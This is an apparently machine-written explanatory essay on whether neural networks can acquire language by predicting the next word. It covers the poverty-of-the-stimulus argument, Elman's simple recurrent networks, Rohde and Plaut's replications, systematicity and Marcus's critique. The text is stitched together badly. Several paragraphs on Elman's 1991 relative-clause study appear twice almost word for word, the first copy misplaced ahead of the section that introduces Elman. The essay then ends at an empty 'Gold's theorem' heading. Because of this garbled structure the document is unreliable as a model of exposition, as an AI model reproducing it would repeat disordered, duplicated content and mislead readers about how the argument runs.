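# Can a neural network acquire language by predicting the next word?

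## The claim, and what would count as acquiring a language

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Today's large ones are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, and nobody writes rules of grammar into them. Training consists mostly of repeatedly guessing the next word in an enormous quantity of text (Jeffrey Elman had tried the idea on a very small network in 1990). The resulting models write fluent, grammatical prose, and people disagree sharply about what that shows. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that it undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" (quoted in Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language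 models are not about natural language*, call the same models "useless for linguistics". Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, think both extremes are wrong.

The sufficiency claim is that a general-purpose network can acquire language through next-word prediction on text alone. Nearly every term in that claim needs a precise definition before any experiment can test it.

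### Predicting the next word

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in the example divides all its probability among four continuations, though a real model would also assign a little to every other word in its vocabulary. The right-hand column adds each word's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits.

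| Next word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 |

Next-word prediction means training a network to give high probability to the word that actually comes next. No teacher has to supply the right answer, because the text already contains it; course slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training for that reason. If the text goes on with "all", the network incurs a penalty of 1.18 bits. If it goes on with "that", the penalty is 3.64 bits. The training loss is the average of these penalties over all N words of the text:

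loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next word | the words before it)

After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The network learns only through these changes. The loss never reaches zero on new text because people can always continue a text in more than one way.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, and it measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose the text continues "all the fish", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and then "fish" 0.25 (both figures are invented). The three surprisals are 1.18, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.39, or about 2.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if there were 2.6 equally likely words to choose from.

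Two complications matter later. Modern models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Also, a low surprisal does not mean that a sentence is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. Anyone using a model's probabilities to test its knowledge of grammar has to control for factors such as word frequency.

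### What "general-purpose" can mean

In this debate, a general-purpose learner is one without machinery dedicated to language. It still prefers some rules over others, because a learner with no preferences could not learn. Suppose a network has seen some examples labelled yes or no and must guess the label of a new one. Of all the conceivable rules that fit the examples so far, exactly half label the new one yes and half label it no. Without a preference among those rules, the network can only guess at random. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems (reviewed in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

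A learner gets above 50% on the problems that actually occur because of its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Futrell and Mahowald compare asking how much one can learn "from the data alone" to asking how close a runner can get to the finish line when the starting point isn't given.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are largely biased towards simplicity. They measured the simplicity of a number sequence by the length of the shortest expression that generates it, and found that GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simpler sequences. So did untrained GPT models with random parameters. The researchers also converted tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision, which were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. Because the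 bias helps with data like flight delays, it is not specific to grammar.

It is harder to be sure about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer processes each position in a text by drawing on earlier positions through learned weights, a mechanism called attention. The philosopher Gabe Dupre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* that engineers designed this mechanism with language in mind, to link words that are far apart. It might therefore contain something like the preference for nested structure that some linguists think is innate in children. But the same design now works well on images and many other kinds of data, so any such preference is probably not specific to language.

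### The poverty of the stimulus

The main argument against the sufficiency claim predates the models by decades. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that adults know things about their language that they could not have worked out from what they heard as children. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and Dupre divides it into five premises in *Innateness and Language*. His example is how English moves auxiliaries, helping verbs such as "is" and "will", to form questions.

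1. Children acquire some piece of linguistic knowledge. English speakers know that "The man who is tall is in the room" becomes "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and never "Is the man who tall is in the room?"
2. Children hear a certain body of speech, perhaps with information about the situation. Chomsky assumed that it contains plenty of simple pairs like "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?", and few or no questions of the longer kind.
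3. Children have general learning abilities, such as finding statistical patterns.
4. Those abilities, applied to that speech, do not yield the knowledge. The simple pairs fit the rule "move the first auxiliary to the front" just as well as the rule "move the main auxiliary to the front". Finding the first auxiliary takes only an ability to track word order, so a general learner should settle on that rule and produce the bad question. Children do not.
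5. Whatever innate factor makes up the difference is specific to language.

The first four premises, if true, show that something innate guides the child, beyond general learning abilities. They show that it is an innate faculty for language only if the fifth is also true. The example illustrates structure dependence, which means that rules of grammar refer to phrases and their nesting rather than to the linear position of words.

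The second premise depends heavily on what counts as evidence. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, Pearl (2021) distinguishes positive evidence, which shows that a form is possible, from negative evidence, which shows that it is not. Evidence can also be direct, when it consists of the construction to be learned, or indirect, when the learner has to infer its relevance. Hearing "Is the man who is tall in the room?" is direct positive evidence for the right question rule. "No, honey, you can't say that" is direct negative evidence, which children rarely get and, Pearl reports, seem to ignore when they do. Parents more often rephrase what the child said. If a child says "I saw this penguin did what" and the parent answers "Right, you saw what this penguin did", an astute child could take that as indirect negative evidence against the first version. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty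 of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) give an example of indirect positive evidence, in which a learner uses what it knows about questions with "what" or "who" to work out other sentences with a fronted phrase, such as "Beans, I like".

Children do hear direct positive evidence for the question rule. Legate and Yang put it below 0.1% of the sentences that adults address to children, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in their own material. An exchange in 2002 addressed whether that is enough. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, left open whether language is learnable without innate grammar, and argued that linguists had not done the work to show that it isn't. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, answered that finding some of the crucial sentences does not show that there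 are enough of them. Fodor and Crowther, in *Understanding stimulus poverty arguments*, instead based the nativist case on the lack of systematic negative evidence. Dupre's example "What will Selim sell and his bike?" illustrates the problem. Every English speaker rejects this sentence, but a child hears only acceptable sentences, and at first sight its absence from the child's experience looks no different from the absence of countless good sentences that nobody happened to say.

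Nativists conclude that children are born with language-specific constraints, often called Universal Grammar. In Chomsky's early theories, the child knows in advance which types of rule are possible. Later theories proposed universal principles and a set of switches whose settings differ between languages. In the current Minimalist Program, linguists try to reduce the constraints to little more than one operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. Empiricists answer that the speech children hear is richer than the second premise allows, or that general learning is more powerful than the fourth allows. Empiricists also accept that children have some innate abilities. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for example, credits children with innate systems for recognising patterns, reading intentions and sharing attention, none of them specific to language. Pearl cautions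 both sides that "prior" knowledge need not be innate, since a child may apply what it learned from one problem to a later one.

For a long time the fourth premise rested on intuition, because nobody could say what a powerful general learner would conclude from a given body of speech. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, regard this as a weakness of the argument. They suggest that it might be addressed by training a neural network on the speech in question and looking at what the network does.

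### Three strengths of the sufficiency claim

The claim that predicting the next word is enough to acquire a language has an in-principle version, a child-scale version and a child-like version. Evidence for one is often presented as if it were evidence for another.

The in-principle version of the claim is that some network can learn a language from some amount of text, however large. The opposing view is that no amount of exposure is enough without built-in grammar. A single network that learned a language without built-in grammar would refute it. Millière and Buckner note that this view has become less popular among linguists but still appears in at least one popular textbook, and they think today's models seriously challenge it.

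The child-scale version of the claim is that a network can learn a language from as much of it as a child hears. The success of large commercial models is no evidence for this, since they train on tens of trillions of tokens and a child hears a few million words a year. Testing the claim requires smaller experiments, and Warstadt and Bowman (2022) set out how to reason from them in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*. For example, researchers could remove from the training text every sentence with clauses nested as deeply as those in "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", then test whether the network still prefers "lives" to "live" in that sentence. If it does, the network didn't need direct exposure to such sentences, and children probably don't either, provided the network had no other advantage over them. We would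 learn much less about children from a failure, because the network also lacks eyes, ears and anyone to talk to, and it might have needed any of these.

The proviso is hard to meet, though. Models typically train on edited, punctuated prose and have a far larger working memory than children. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that even the studies with child-sized data match children's circumstances poorly.

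The strongest version of the claim, the child-like one, is that the network learns as children do, by similar means and with similar mistakes. For example, Dupre recounts that young Mandarin learners take the equivalent of "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" to mean that he ordered neither. Mandarin-speaking adults take it to mean that he skipped at least one of the two, so the children cannot have picked up their reading, which is the English one, from their parents. A network that learned Mandarin without going through this stage would satisfy the child-scale version but not the child-like one.

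A network does not have to learn as children do to defeat the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The argument's fourth premise concerns what is learnable, so a network that acquired language from the same input as children, without a built-in language bias, would refute it even if it learned very differently. But such a network would not show that children lack innate grammar. Warstadt and Bowman observe that a creature born with useful knowledge has a head start over one that must acquire it, so evolution could have built in something that was also learnable.

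### Form, meaning and knowledge

"Acquiring a language" is also ambiguous. It can mean mastering form, which is knowing which sentences are well formed and how their parts agree and nest, or mastering meaning, which involves what sentences convey and what words refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, hold that a system trained on form alone can never learn meaning, however good its grammar. Others divide mastery of meaning into the ability to relate words to one another (giving definitions, drawing inferences) and the ability to connect them to things (picking out the chair when someone says "chair"). One can therefore consistently accept the sufficiency claim for grammar but reject it for meaning, or accept it for relating words to one another but reject it for connecting them to things.

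Even for grammar, producing the right sentences may not be enough. Dupre stresses that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments concern what people know, and only indirectly what they say. If a network told grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones by a trick that no speaker uses, it would not have acquired the knowledge whose origin those arguments try to explain. This seems right, but the standard is hard to apply because linguists disagree about what speakers know. In practice, researchers first test behaviour on sentences where the likely tricks would fail, and then look inside the network.

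### Why base models are the clean test

The chat assistants most people use are poor evidence on the sufficiency claim because they are not trained only on prediction. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only on prediction, and continue its training on questions with answers and commands with suitable responses, a step that Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning. They then train the model using feedback. In the common method that Millière and Buckner describe, people rank the model's responses, a second model learns to score responses as those people would, and developers train the first model to produce responses that score highly. Developers may also reward correct solutions to problems, and many assistants learn from images as well as text.

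With these additions, one cannot tell how much of an assistant's success comes from prediction. A low ranking for a garbled answer works as negative evidence, which children are supposed to lack. Images supply grounding, a connection between words and things outside language. Feedback may provide some grounding even without images, since it holds the model's statements to a standard outside the text.

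Base models are also imperfect tests of learning from next-word prediction alone. Their web training text includes grammar guides and linguistics papers that label example sentences as bad, so they get some direct negative evidence too. Some much-studied models, such as Google's BERT, are not strictly next-word predictors but masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. For these reasons, many of the most informative experiments use small base models that researchers train from scratch on text they have chosen and can search for relevant sentences.

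In the 1991 study, Elman added relative clauses. The vocabulary contained eight common nouns ("boy", "boys" and so on), the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms, "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects. Some verbs required an object, some allowed one and some excluded one. Relative clauses could interrupt any of these patterns and contain further relative clauses.

In "Dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" must be singular to agree with "dog", although the nearest noun before it is the plural "boys". A learner might conclude from simple sentences that a verb agrees with the noun just before it, and would then choose "see". The object of "feed" is also a problem, because objects normally come after the verb, but here the object is "dog", which comes before it.

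The network had 26 input units, 26 output units and 70 main hidden units, with two extra layers of 10 units each to compress the word codes. After training, Elman tested it on newly generated sentences, and it scored 0.852 on the same measure of proportions. One test sentence was "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "boys who Mary", the network correctly favoured verbs that require an object, since "boys" has to be the object of the verb. After "chases", it predicted another verb, although a noun must follow "chases" in a simple sentence. The verb was plural, agreeing with "boys" rather than "Mary".

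The 70 hidden activations define a point in a 70-dimensional space, and this point moves along a path as the network reads a sentence. Elman chose which dimensions to plot using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared the paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause, which is identical in both sentences, and came together after the main verb, when the number of the subject no longer mattered.

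Other components showed how clauses were nested. A relative clause traced roughly the same shape as a main clause but in a shifted position, and a clause inside that one shifted it again. After about three levels, the positions became too blurred to be reliable. Elman did not consider this a serious problem, because people also lose track of sentences like "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away". A linguist might reply that people know the rule and fail on such sentences only because their memory is limited, while the network has no rule apart from its performance.

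These plots show that the information was present in the network in a form that suits the task, but they do not prove that the network used the second component to predict verbs. Researchers who study modern networks test for such use by altering an internal state and checking whether the prediction changes.

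## What Elman's networks learned by predicting the next word

Some of the earliest experiments of this kind used tiny networks and artificial text. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, generated the text with a program, so he knew every regularity in it. He wanted a network to process things that unfold over time, as speech does. Other researchers often presented a whole sequence at once, with a separate group of input units for each position. That sets a maximum length in advance and makes a pattern hard to recognise when it moves. For example, 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same run of three ones but share only one active input position. Elman instead presented one item at a time and gave the network access to its own previous state.

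### The simple recurrent network

A neural network consists of units, each with an activation (here a number between 0 and 1), and of weighted connections between the units. Elman's design, the simple recurrent network, has input units for the current word, output units for the prediction, and hidden units in between. It also has context units, one for each hidden unit, which hold a copy of the hidden activations from the previous step. In symbols:

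h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t−1))

y(t) = f(V h(t))

Here x(t) is the current word, h(t) the hidden activations, h(t−1) the copy of the previous hidden activations in the context units, and y(t) the prediction. W, U and V are tables of weights, and f maps every result to a value between 0 and 1. Each word is a list of zeros with a single 1 in an arbitrary position, so the code for "plate" is no more like the code for "glass" than like the code for "chase".

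The table follows the network through "woman smash plate", a sentence from Elman's training text, in which verbs had no endings. The next sentence began with "cat".

| Input word | Context units hold | Next word in the text | What the grammar allows next |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | the state left by the previous sentence | smash | a verb that can have a human subject |
| smash | the state after "woman" | plate | something breakable |
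| plate | the state after "woman smash" | cat | a noun that can begin a sentence |

In each row, the network computes its hidden activations and its prediction. The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually comes next and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Then the network copies its hidden activations into the context units, and the next word arrives. The network needs this context because a noun has the same input code at the start of a sentence, where a verb comes next, and in third place, where a new sentence comes next.

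Since h(t−1) depends on h(t−2), which depends on h(t−3), and so on, the hidden units can retain a trace of every earlier word. But training treats the context as a given input and does not correct the earlier calculations that produced it. The network can therefore learn to use an earlier word only if the context already happens to contain some trace of it.

### Why prediction

Elman wanted a training task whose correct answers come from the environment. Some earlier language networks were trained to label the agent or theme of a sentence, using labels that a researcher had to provide. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman objected that this approach takes the linguist's labels for granted and doesn't explain where a learner would get them. In prediction, the correct answer is the next word. Reproducing the current word would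 also need no teacher, but it requires no memory for word order.

Elman also cited evidence that people predict as they listen, since unexpected words produce distinctive electrical activity in the brain. He suggested that a failed prediction could partly replace the corrections that children rarely get. He did not think prediction was a language learner's main goal.

### From bits to word classes

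The 1990 paper reports four simulations of increasing difficulty. In every one, the network had as many context units as hidden units.

| Task | Input, hidden and output units | Training sequence | Passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or over time | 1, 2, 1 | 3,000 bits | 600 |
| ba, dii, guuu | 6, 20, 6 | 1,000 random consonants, each with its vowels added | 200 |
| Word boundaries | 5, 20, 5 | 4,963 letters (200 sentences, vocabulary of 15 words) | 10 |
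| Word classes | 31, 150, 31 | about 27,500 words (10,000 sentences, vocabulary of 29 words) | 6 |

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Elman's sequence consisted of two random bits, then their exclusive-or, then two more random bits, and so on. Only every third bit was predictable, and predicting it required both of the bits before it. After training, the network's prediction error fell at every third bit. The individual outputs showed that the network applied the rule at every position, even where the next bit was random, so it had learned the rule without learning where each group of three began.

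In the second sequence, the consonants b, d and g came in random order, but one "a" always followed b, two "i"s followed d and three "u"s followed g. Predicting the next letter requires a memory of more than one letter, because a "u" may or may not be the last of the three. The network's error was low on vowels and high on consonants. Elman had coded each letter as six features, so he could also look at the error on each feature. When a consonant was due, the network correctly predicted a consonant, even though it could not predict which one.

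In the third simulation, Elman ran whole sentences together without spaces, as in "manyyearsagoaboyandgirl", and had the network predict the next letter. The error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so peaks in the error roughly marked the word boundaries. The cue is imperfect, since the "y" in "they" was ambiguous, presumably because "the" is also a word. Elman offered this only as proof that the sequence contains a usable cue, not as a model of how children find words. Infants seem to be sensitive to a similar cue. In *Neural Network Models of Language Acquisition and Processing*, Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala connect Elman's result with a 1996 study by Saffran, Aslin and Newport of how infants use the predictability of syllables to detect words.

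The simulation of word classes matters most for grammar. The generator made sentences by filling short templates, such as a human noun, a verb of destruction and a breakable object, with random words from each class. The network's error in predicting the actual next word was 0.88, not much better than the 1.0 scored by a network that switches off all its outputs. Much of that error was unavoidable because the generator chose words at random. Elman therefore compared the outputs with how often each word followed each possible beginning of a sentence in the corpus. Measured against these frequencies, the error was only 0.053. The network also scored 0.916 on a measure of whether its outputs were in the right proportions, where 1 is perfect.

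To find out how it did this, Elman recorded the 150 hidden activations each time a word came in and averaged them for each of the 29 words. He then drew a tree using hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items into small groups and those groups into larger ones. The main division in the tree was between nouns and verbs. The verbs fell into groups according to whether they require, allow or exclude an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The network had no information about size, but words like "dragon" and "monster" ended up together because they occur with the same verbs.

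Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such a tree by itself. A hidden state partly reflects the preceding words, and nouns of one class tend to follow the same words, so the averaged states for those nouns might be similar even in an untrained network. Elman then clustered all the individual states without averaging and got the same tree, with no occurrence of any word in another word's branch. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) provides a more direct check, since it found no discernible structure in the hidden states of a later network of the same type before training.

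Elman also tried a new word, "zog". He generated 10,000 more sentences with "zog" in place of "man" and ran them through the trained network with its weights frozen. In the resulting tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. The network had learned nothing about the input code for "zog", so the context must have put it there. When "zog" arrived, the network was already in a state in which a human noun was likely. Plate's worry applies more strongly to this result, because Elman describes the check on individual states only for the original words. Still, the result illustrates how a learner could guess the class of an unfamiliar word from its position.

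### Agreement across relative clauses

Sentences of two or three words show little of the hierarchical structure of grammar, so in the 1991 study Elman added relative clauses. The vocabulary contained eight common nouns ("boy", "boys" and so on), the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms, "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects. Some verbs required an object, some allowed one and some could not take one. Relative clauses could interrupt any of these patterns and contain further relative clauses.

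In "Dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" must be singular to agree with "dog", although the nearest noun before it is the plural "boys". A learner that had concluded from simple sentences that a verb agrees with the noun just before it would choose "see". The object of "feed" is also a problem, because an object normally comes after its verb, but here the object is "dog", which comes before it.

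The network had 26 input units, 26 output units and 70 main hidden units, with two extra layers of 10 units to compress the word codes. After training, Elman tested it on newly generated sentences, and it scored 0.852 on the same measure of proportions. When given "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network correctly favoured verbs that require an object after "boys who Mary", because "boys" has to be the object of the verb. After "chases", it predicted another verb, although in a simple sentence a noun must follow "chases". The predicted verb was plural, agreeing with "boys" and not with "Mary".

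The 70 hidden activations define a point in a 70-dimensional space, and this point moves along a path as the network reads a sentence. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, to choose which dimensions to plot. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause, which is identical in both sentences, and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer mattered.

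Other components showed how clauses were nested. A relative clause traced roughly the same shape as a main clause but in a shifted position, and a clause inside that one was shifted again. After about three levels, the positions became too blurred to be reliable. Elman thought this gradual limit was realistic, because people also lose track of sentences like "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away". A linguist might reply that people know the rule and fail on such sentences only because their memory is limited, while the network has no rule apart from its performance.

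These plots show that the network contained the information in a form suited to the task, but they do not prove that it used the second component to choose its verbs. Researchers who study modern networks test for such use by altering an internal state and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Did the network have to start small?

In the 1991 study, Elman trained the network first on 10,000 simple sentences and then on sets in which 25%, 50% and finally 75% of the sentences had relative clauses, with five passes through each set. He trained it in stages because training on the full mixture from the start had failed. The 1993 paper examines that failure. The network got some agreements right across long distances but made mistakes across short ones, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". Elman got the same result with different starting weights, architectures and training settings.

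The staged training is unrealistic because children hear complex sentences from the beginning. So Elman kept the text constant and changed the network instead. In the first phase, he wiped the context units after every third or fourth word, so that the network could only learn from short stretches. He then lengthened the interval in steps and finally stopped wiping them. The first phase took twelve passes instead of five, but the network ended up as good as the one trained on staged text.

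Elman's explanation is that the full mixture of simple and complex sentences offers too many false solutions. Word class, number, the type of verb and the depth of nesting all affect what comes next, and they interact. A network trained on all of this at once can settle on weights that work fairly well but do not separate these factors, and small corrections will not lead it to a better solution. Short stretches of text contain little or no nesting, so the network can learn the basic classes from them first, and those classes then restrict what it can learn later. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way, an idea close to the "less is more" proposal of the psychologist Elissa Newport. He acknowledged that restricting early input does not always help learning. For example, a network that learns exclusive-or without seeing the case where both inputs are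 1 will typically learn "or" instead and be unable to recover.

The finding was a problem for the claim that prediction is sufficient. If prediction works only with carefully ordered text or a memory that matures on schedule, then the learner needs something else too, even if it is not grammar.

Later experiments contradicted it. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, built six versions of a grammar like Elman's. One had only number agreement. The other five added restrictions based on meaning (only dogs bark, for example), which applied between a main clause and its relative clause to varying degrees. For each version they trained 20 networks on staged text and 20 on the full mixture, 240 in all. Staged text did not do better with any of the six grammars, and overall it did worse. Among the grammars with meaning restrictions, its disadvantage was largest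 when the restrictions always held between clauses. The disadvantage was also particularly large with the grammar that had only agreement.

Rohde and Plaut explain that such networks learn short-range regularities first and build up to longer ones, so nobody has to simplify the text for them. Restrictions on meaning help because the words inside a relative clause then carry hints about the noun outside it, which keeps the network's trace of that noun useful throughout the clause. They found one grammar for which starting small helped, but every sentence in it was complex and the relative clauses had no connection with the main clause.

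Rohde and Plaut reran the comparison with training settings close to Elman's, including much smaller starting weights and a much higher learning rate. Training on the full mixture still worked better than training on staged text, with an error of 0.088 against 0.107. But both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they had achieved with their own settings. The most likely explanation for the failure of Elman's network is that his settings were poor, though this does not explain why staging helped his network and not theirs.

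In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut concluded that neither simplified text nor limited memory is necessary. They found that these restrictions start to hinder learning as the artificial language becomes more like English. Their case is stronger than Elman's because they ran many more networks and searched widely for good settings. Entrants to BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on limited text, have since tried many ways of ordering text from simple to complex, mostly with little benefit.

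### Systematicity

In 1988, before these results, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that networks of this type could not explain thought and language. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A system that manipulates symbols can easily have it, because the two sentences contain the same parts in different arrangements. But if a network represents a sentence by activating one unit for John, one for loving and one for Mary, the same three units are active for both sentences, and nothing indicates who loves whom.

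In Elman's networks, the hidden state after a word reflects both the word and its context. In the 1990 network, the states for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly clustered apart from those for "boy" at the end, and the states for "girl" divided similarly. So the network distinguished first from last position in roughly the same way for both nouns. Elman compared the hidden state to the state of a combination lock, which depends on which numbers someone entered and in what order, although the numbers are no longer inside the lock.

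This reply is incomplete, because "boy" and "girl" had both occurred in both positions during training. Robert Hadley argued in 1992 that such networks had only a weak kind of systematicity. A strongly systematic learner can use a word in a grammatical position where it has never encountered that word before. People evidently do this, since nobody has heard every noun as both subject and object.

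In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman tested this with a language of 1,030 possible sentences. Some nouns were so rare that a random sample would need about half a million sentences to be likely to contain every one. He picked a training set of 1,000 in which "boy" was sometimes a subject but never an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network's predictions stayed close to the raw statistics, and it did not treat "boy" as a likely continuation of "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 trials it did. Elman's explanation is that "boy" occurs as the subject of the same verbs as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so its internal representation came to resemble theirs, and the network predicted it as an object because other human nouns occur as objects.

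Elman reports that such a network is less likely to extend a word to a new position if the word is frequent but has never appeared there. This seems desirable because some gaps in English are not accidental. For example, one can say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice".

Other researchers disagreed about even the weaker kind of systematicity. Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, found some ability to handle new combinations of familiar words, contrary to Van der Velde and colleagues (2004). Large language models now handle "Mary loves John" and any number of other new combinations without difficulty, so the objection no longer holds as a claim about what networks can do. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why human thought is systematic as a rule. The same network can become systematic or not, depending on its training data, so its design alone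 does not explain this.

### Words outside the training space

Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that the popular networks of the time could not extend a universal rule to new items as people do, because they could not generalise outside the space that their training examples covered. For example, someone who reads "a rose is a rose" and "a frog is a frog" will complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", without ever having seen the word before.

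This follows from the equations above, in which each output unit has its own row of weights in V and training changes that row according to the unit's own error. If "blicket" never occurs as the next word, training only pushes its output towards zero. Learning that "rose" follows "a rose is a" changes the weights for "rose" but does not usefully change those for "blicket". The "zog" experiment does not answer this, because Elman's network put "zog" among the human nouns when it was an input but had no way of learning to predict it.

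In 1999, Marcus and colleagues added evidence from infants. After listening to syllables in a pattern such as ABA, seven-month-olds could tell that pattern from ABB in new syllables. According to *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019), Marcus and colleagues failed to reproduce this with neural networks and concluded that the failure revealed a limit of all networks without symbols.

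Elman replied that the failure was real but harmless. When every word has its own input unit, he argued, a new word is like a new dimension of perception. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, but this does not show that cats cannot generalise. The infants, by contrast, had months of experience with the sounds that made up the new syllables. Elman had used one unit per word partly to make the task harder, since it removes any similarity between the codes. He showed that a network could also find the word classes when each word was a random pattern spread over many shared units.

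This deals with the coding of new words but not with the rule. Given "a blicket is a", the network can encode "blicket" but cannot carry it over to the end of the sentence. Today's models have largely overcome both problems. They predict tokens, so they receive an invented word as a series of familiar pieces, each of which was the right answer many times in training. Attention also lets a transformer copy any piece from earlier in the text. This could count against Marcus or in his favour, since he had suggested that a different architecture, with operations on symbols, might avoid the limitation.

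### From toy grammars to real text

Elman's training text was much more regular than English. His generator chose words by class, so the text was certain to contain word classes, and a few templates covered every sentence of the 1990 corpus. The networks' success on this text therefore could not show that prediction would work on ordinary language.

In 1963, George Miller and Chomsky gave a reason to expect that a learner could not acquire language from word statistics alone. In one of their examples, 17 words separate the subject "people" from its verb "are". A learner that only counted which words occur together would have to encounter "people" and "are" with every possible string of 17 words between them, which would take far longer than a lifetime. Elman answered that although statistics drive a network's learning, the network learns a function that treats many different strings alike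 instead of storing each one. This is how his 1991 network could handle sentences it had never seen. But he used a vocabulary of two dozen words, so he could not show that the same would happen with tens of thousands.

According to the review by Frank and colleagues, Cairns and others in 1997 trained a network similar to Elman's on transcripts of real speech to children, and it could detect word boundaries, but the cue was weaker than in Elman's text. Gambell and Yang found in 2003 that relying on the predictability of syllables alone misses a great many boundaries. Christiansen, Allen and Seidenberg had already got better results by adding information about stress and the ends of utterances. Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that networks trained on very large collections of ordinary text group words by grammar and meaning, much as Elman's had. John Lewis and Elman applied the simple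 recurrent network to Chomsky's question rule.

The simple recurrent network did not scale well. It has to store everything it remembers in one fixed set of hidden activations. According to Rohde and Plaut, Bengio and colleagues also argued in 1994 that recurrent networks have trouble learning to hold information over long stretches of uninformative input, because the error signal shrinks exponentially as it travels back through earlier time steps. A transformer avoids this by drawing on earlier positions directly. Today's models still use Elman's training task, but with a different architecture and roughly a billion times as much text as his 1990 network.

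## How predicting words can teach grammar without corrections

Elman's networks and modern base models learn without a teacher who rejects bad sentences. Training supplies only text and a penalty for each word the network failed to expect. These penalties can still push the network towards grammar, because following the grammar of the text leads to a lower total penalty than relying on a cruder rule.

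### Why grammar lowers the loss

Take a predictor that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun before it. After "The keys" it correctly expects "are", but after "The keys to the cabinet" it expects "is". Suppose that the nearest noun gives the right answer in 95% of sentences, and that the predictor always gives a probability of 0.9 to the form it favours and 0.1 to the other (all these figures are invented). A second predictor is equally confident but always finds the true subject. A probability of 0.9 for the right form means a surprisal of 0.152 bits, and a probability of 0.1 means 3.322 bits, so the average losses at the verb are:

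nearest noun: 0.95 × 0.152 + 0.05 × 3.322 ≈ 0.31 bits

true subject: 1.00 × 0.152 ≈ 0.15 bits

More than half of the first predictor's loss comes from the 5% of sentences it gets wrong. Adjusting its confidence hardly helps. Its loss is lowest when it gives its favoured form a probability of 0.95, which matches its success rate, and even then the loss is 0.29 bits. The predictor that finds the subject can bring its loss close to zero by raising its confidence towards 1. Gradient descent therefore favours changes that make the predicted verb form depend on the real subject, although the training procedure includes no explicit reference to subjects.

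Prediction puts little pressure on a network to learn rare constructions. If the nearest noun were misleading in only one sentence in a thousand, finding the true subject would reduce the loss by about 0.003 bits per verb. The loss is also the same for a rule and a collection of shortcuts that produces the same predictions. A network could memorise that "are" follows "keys to the cabinet" or learn something more general, depending on its inductive bias.

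### Gold's theorem

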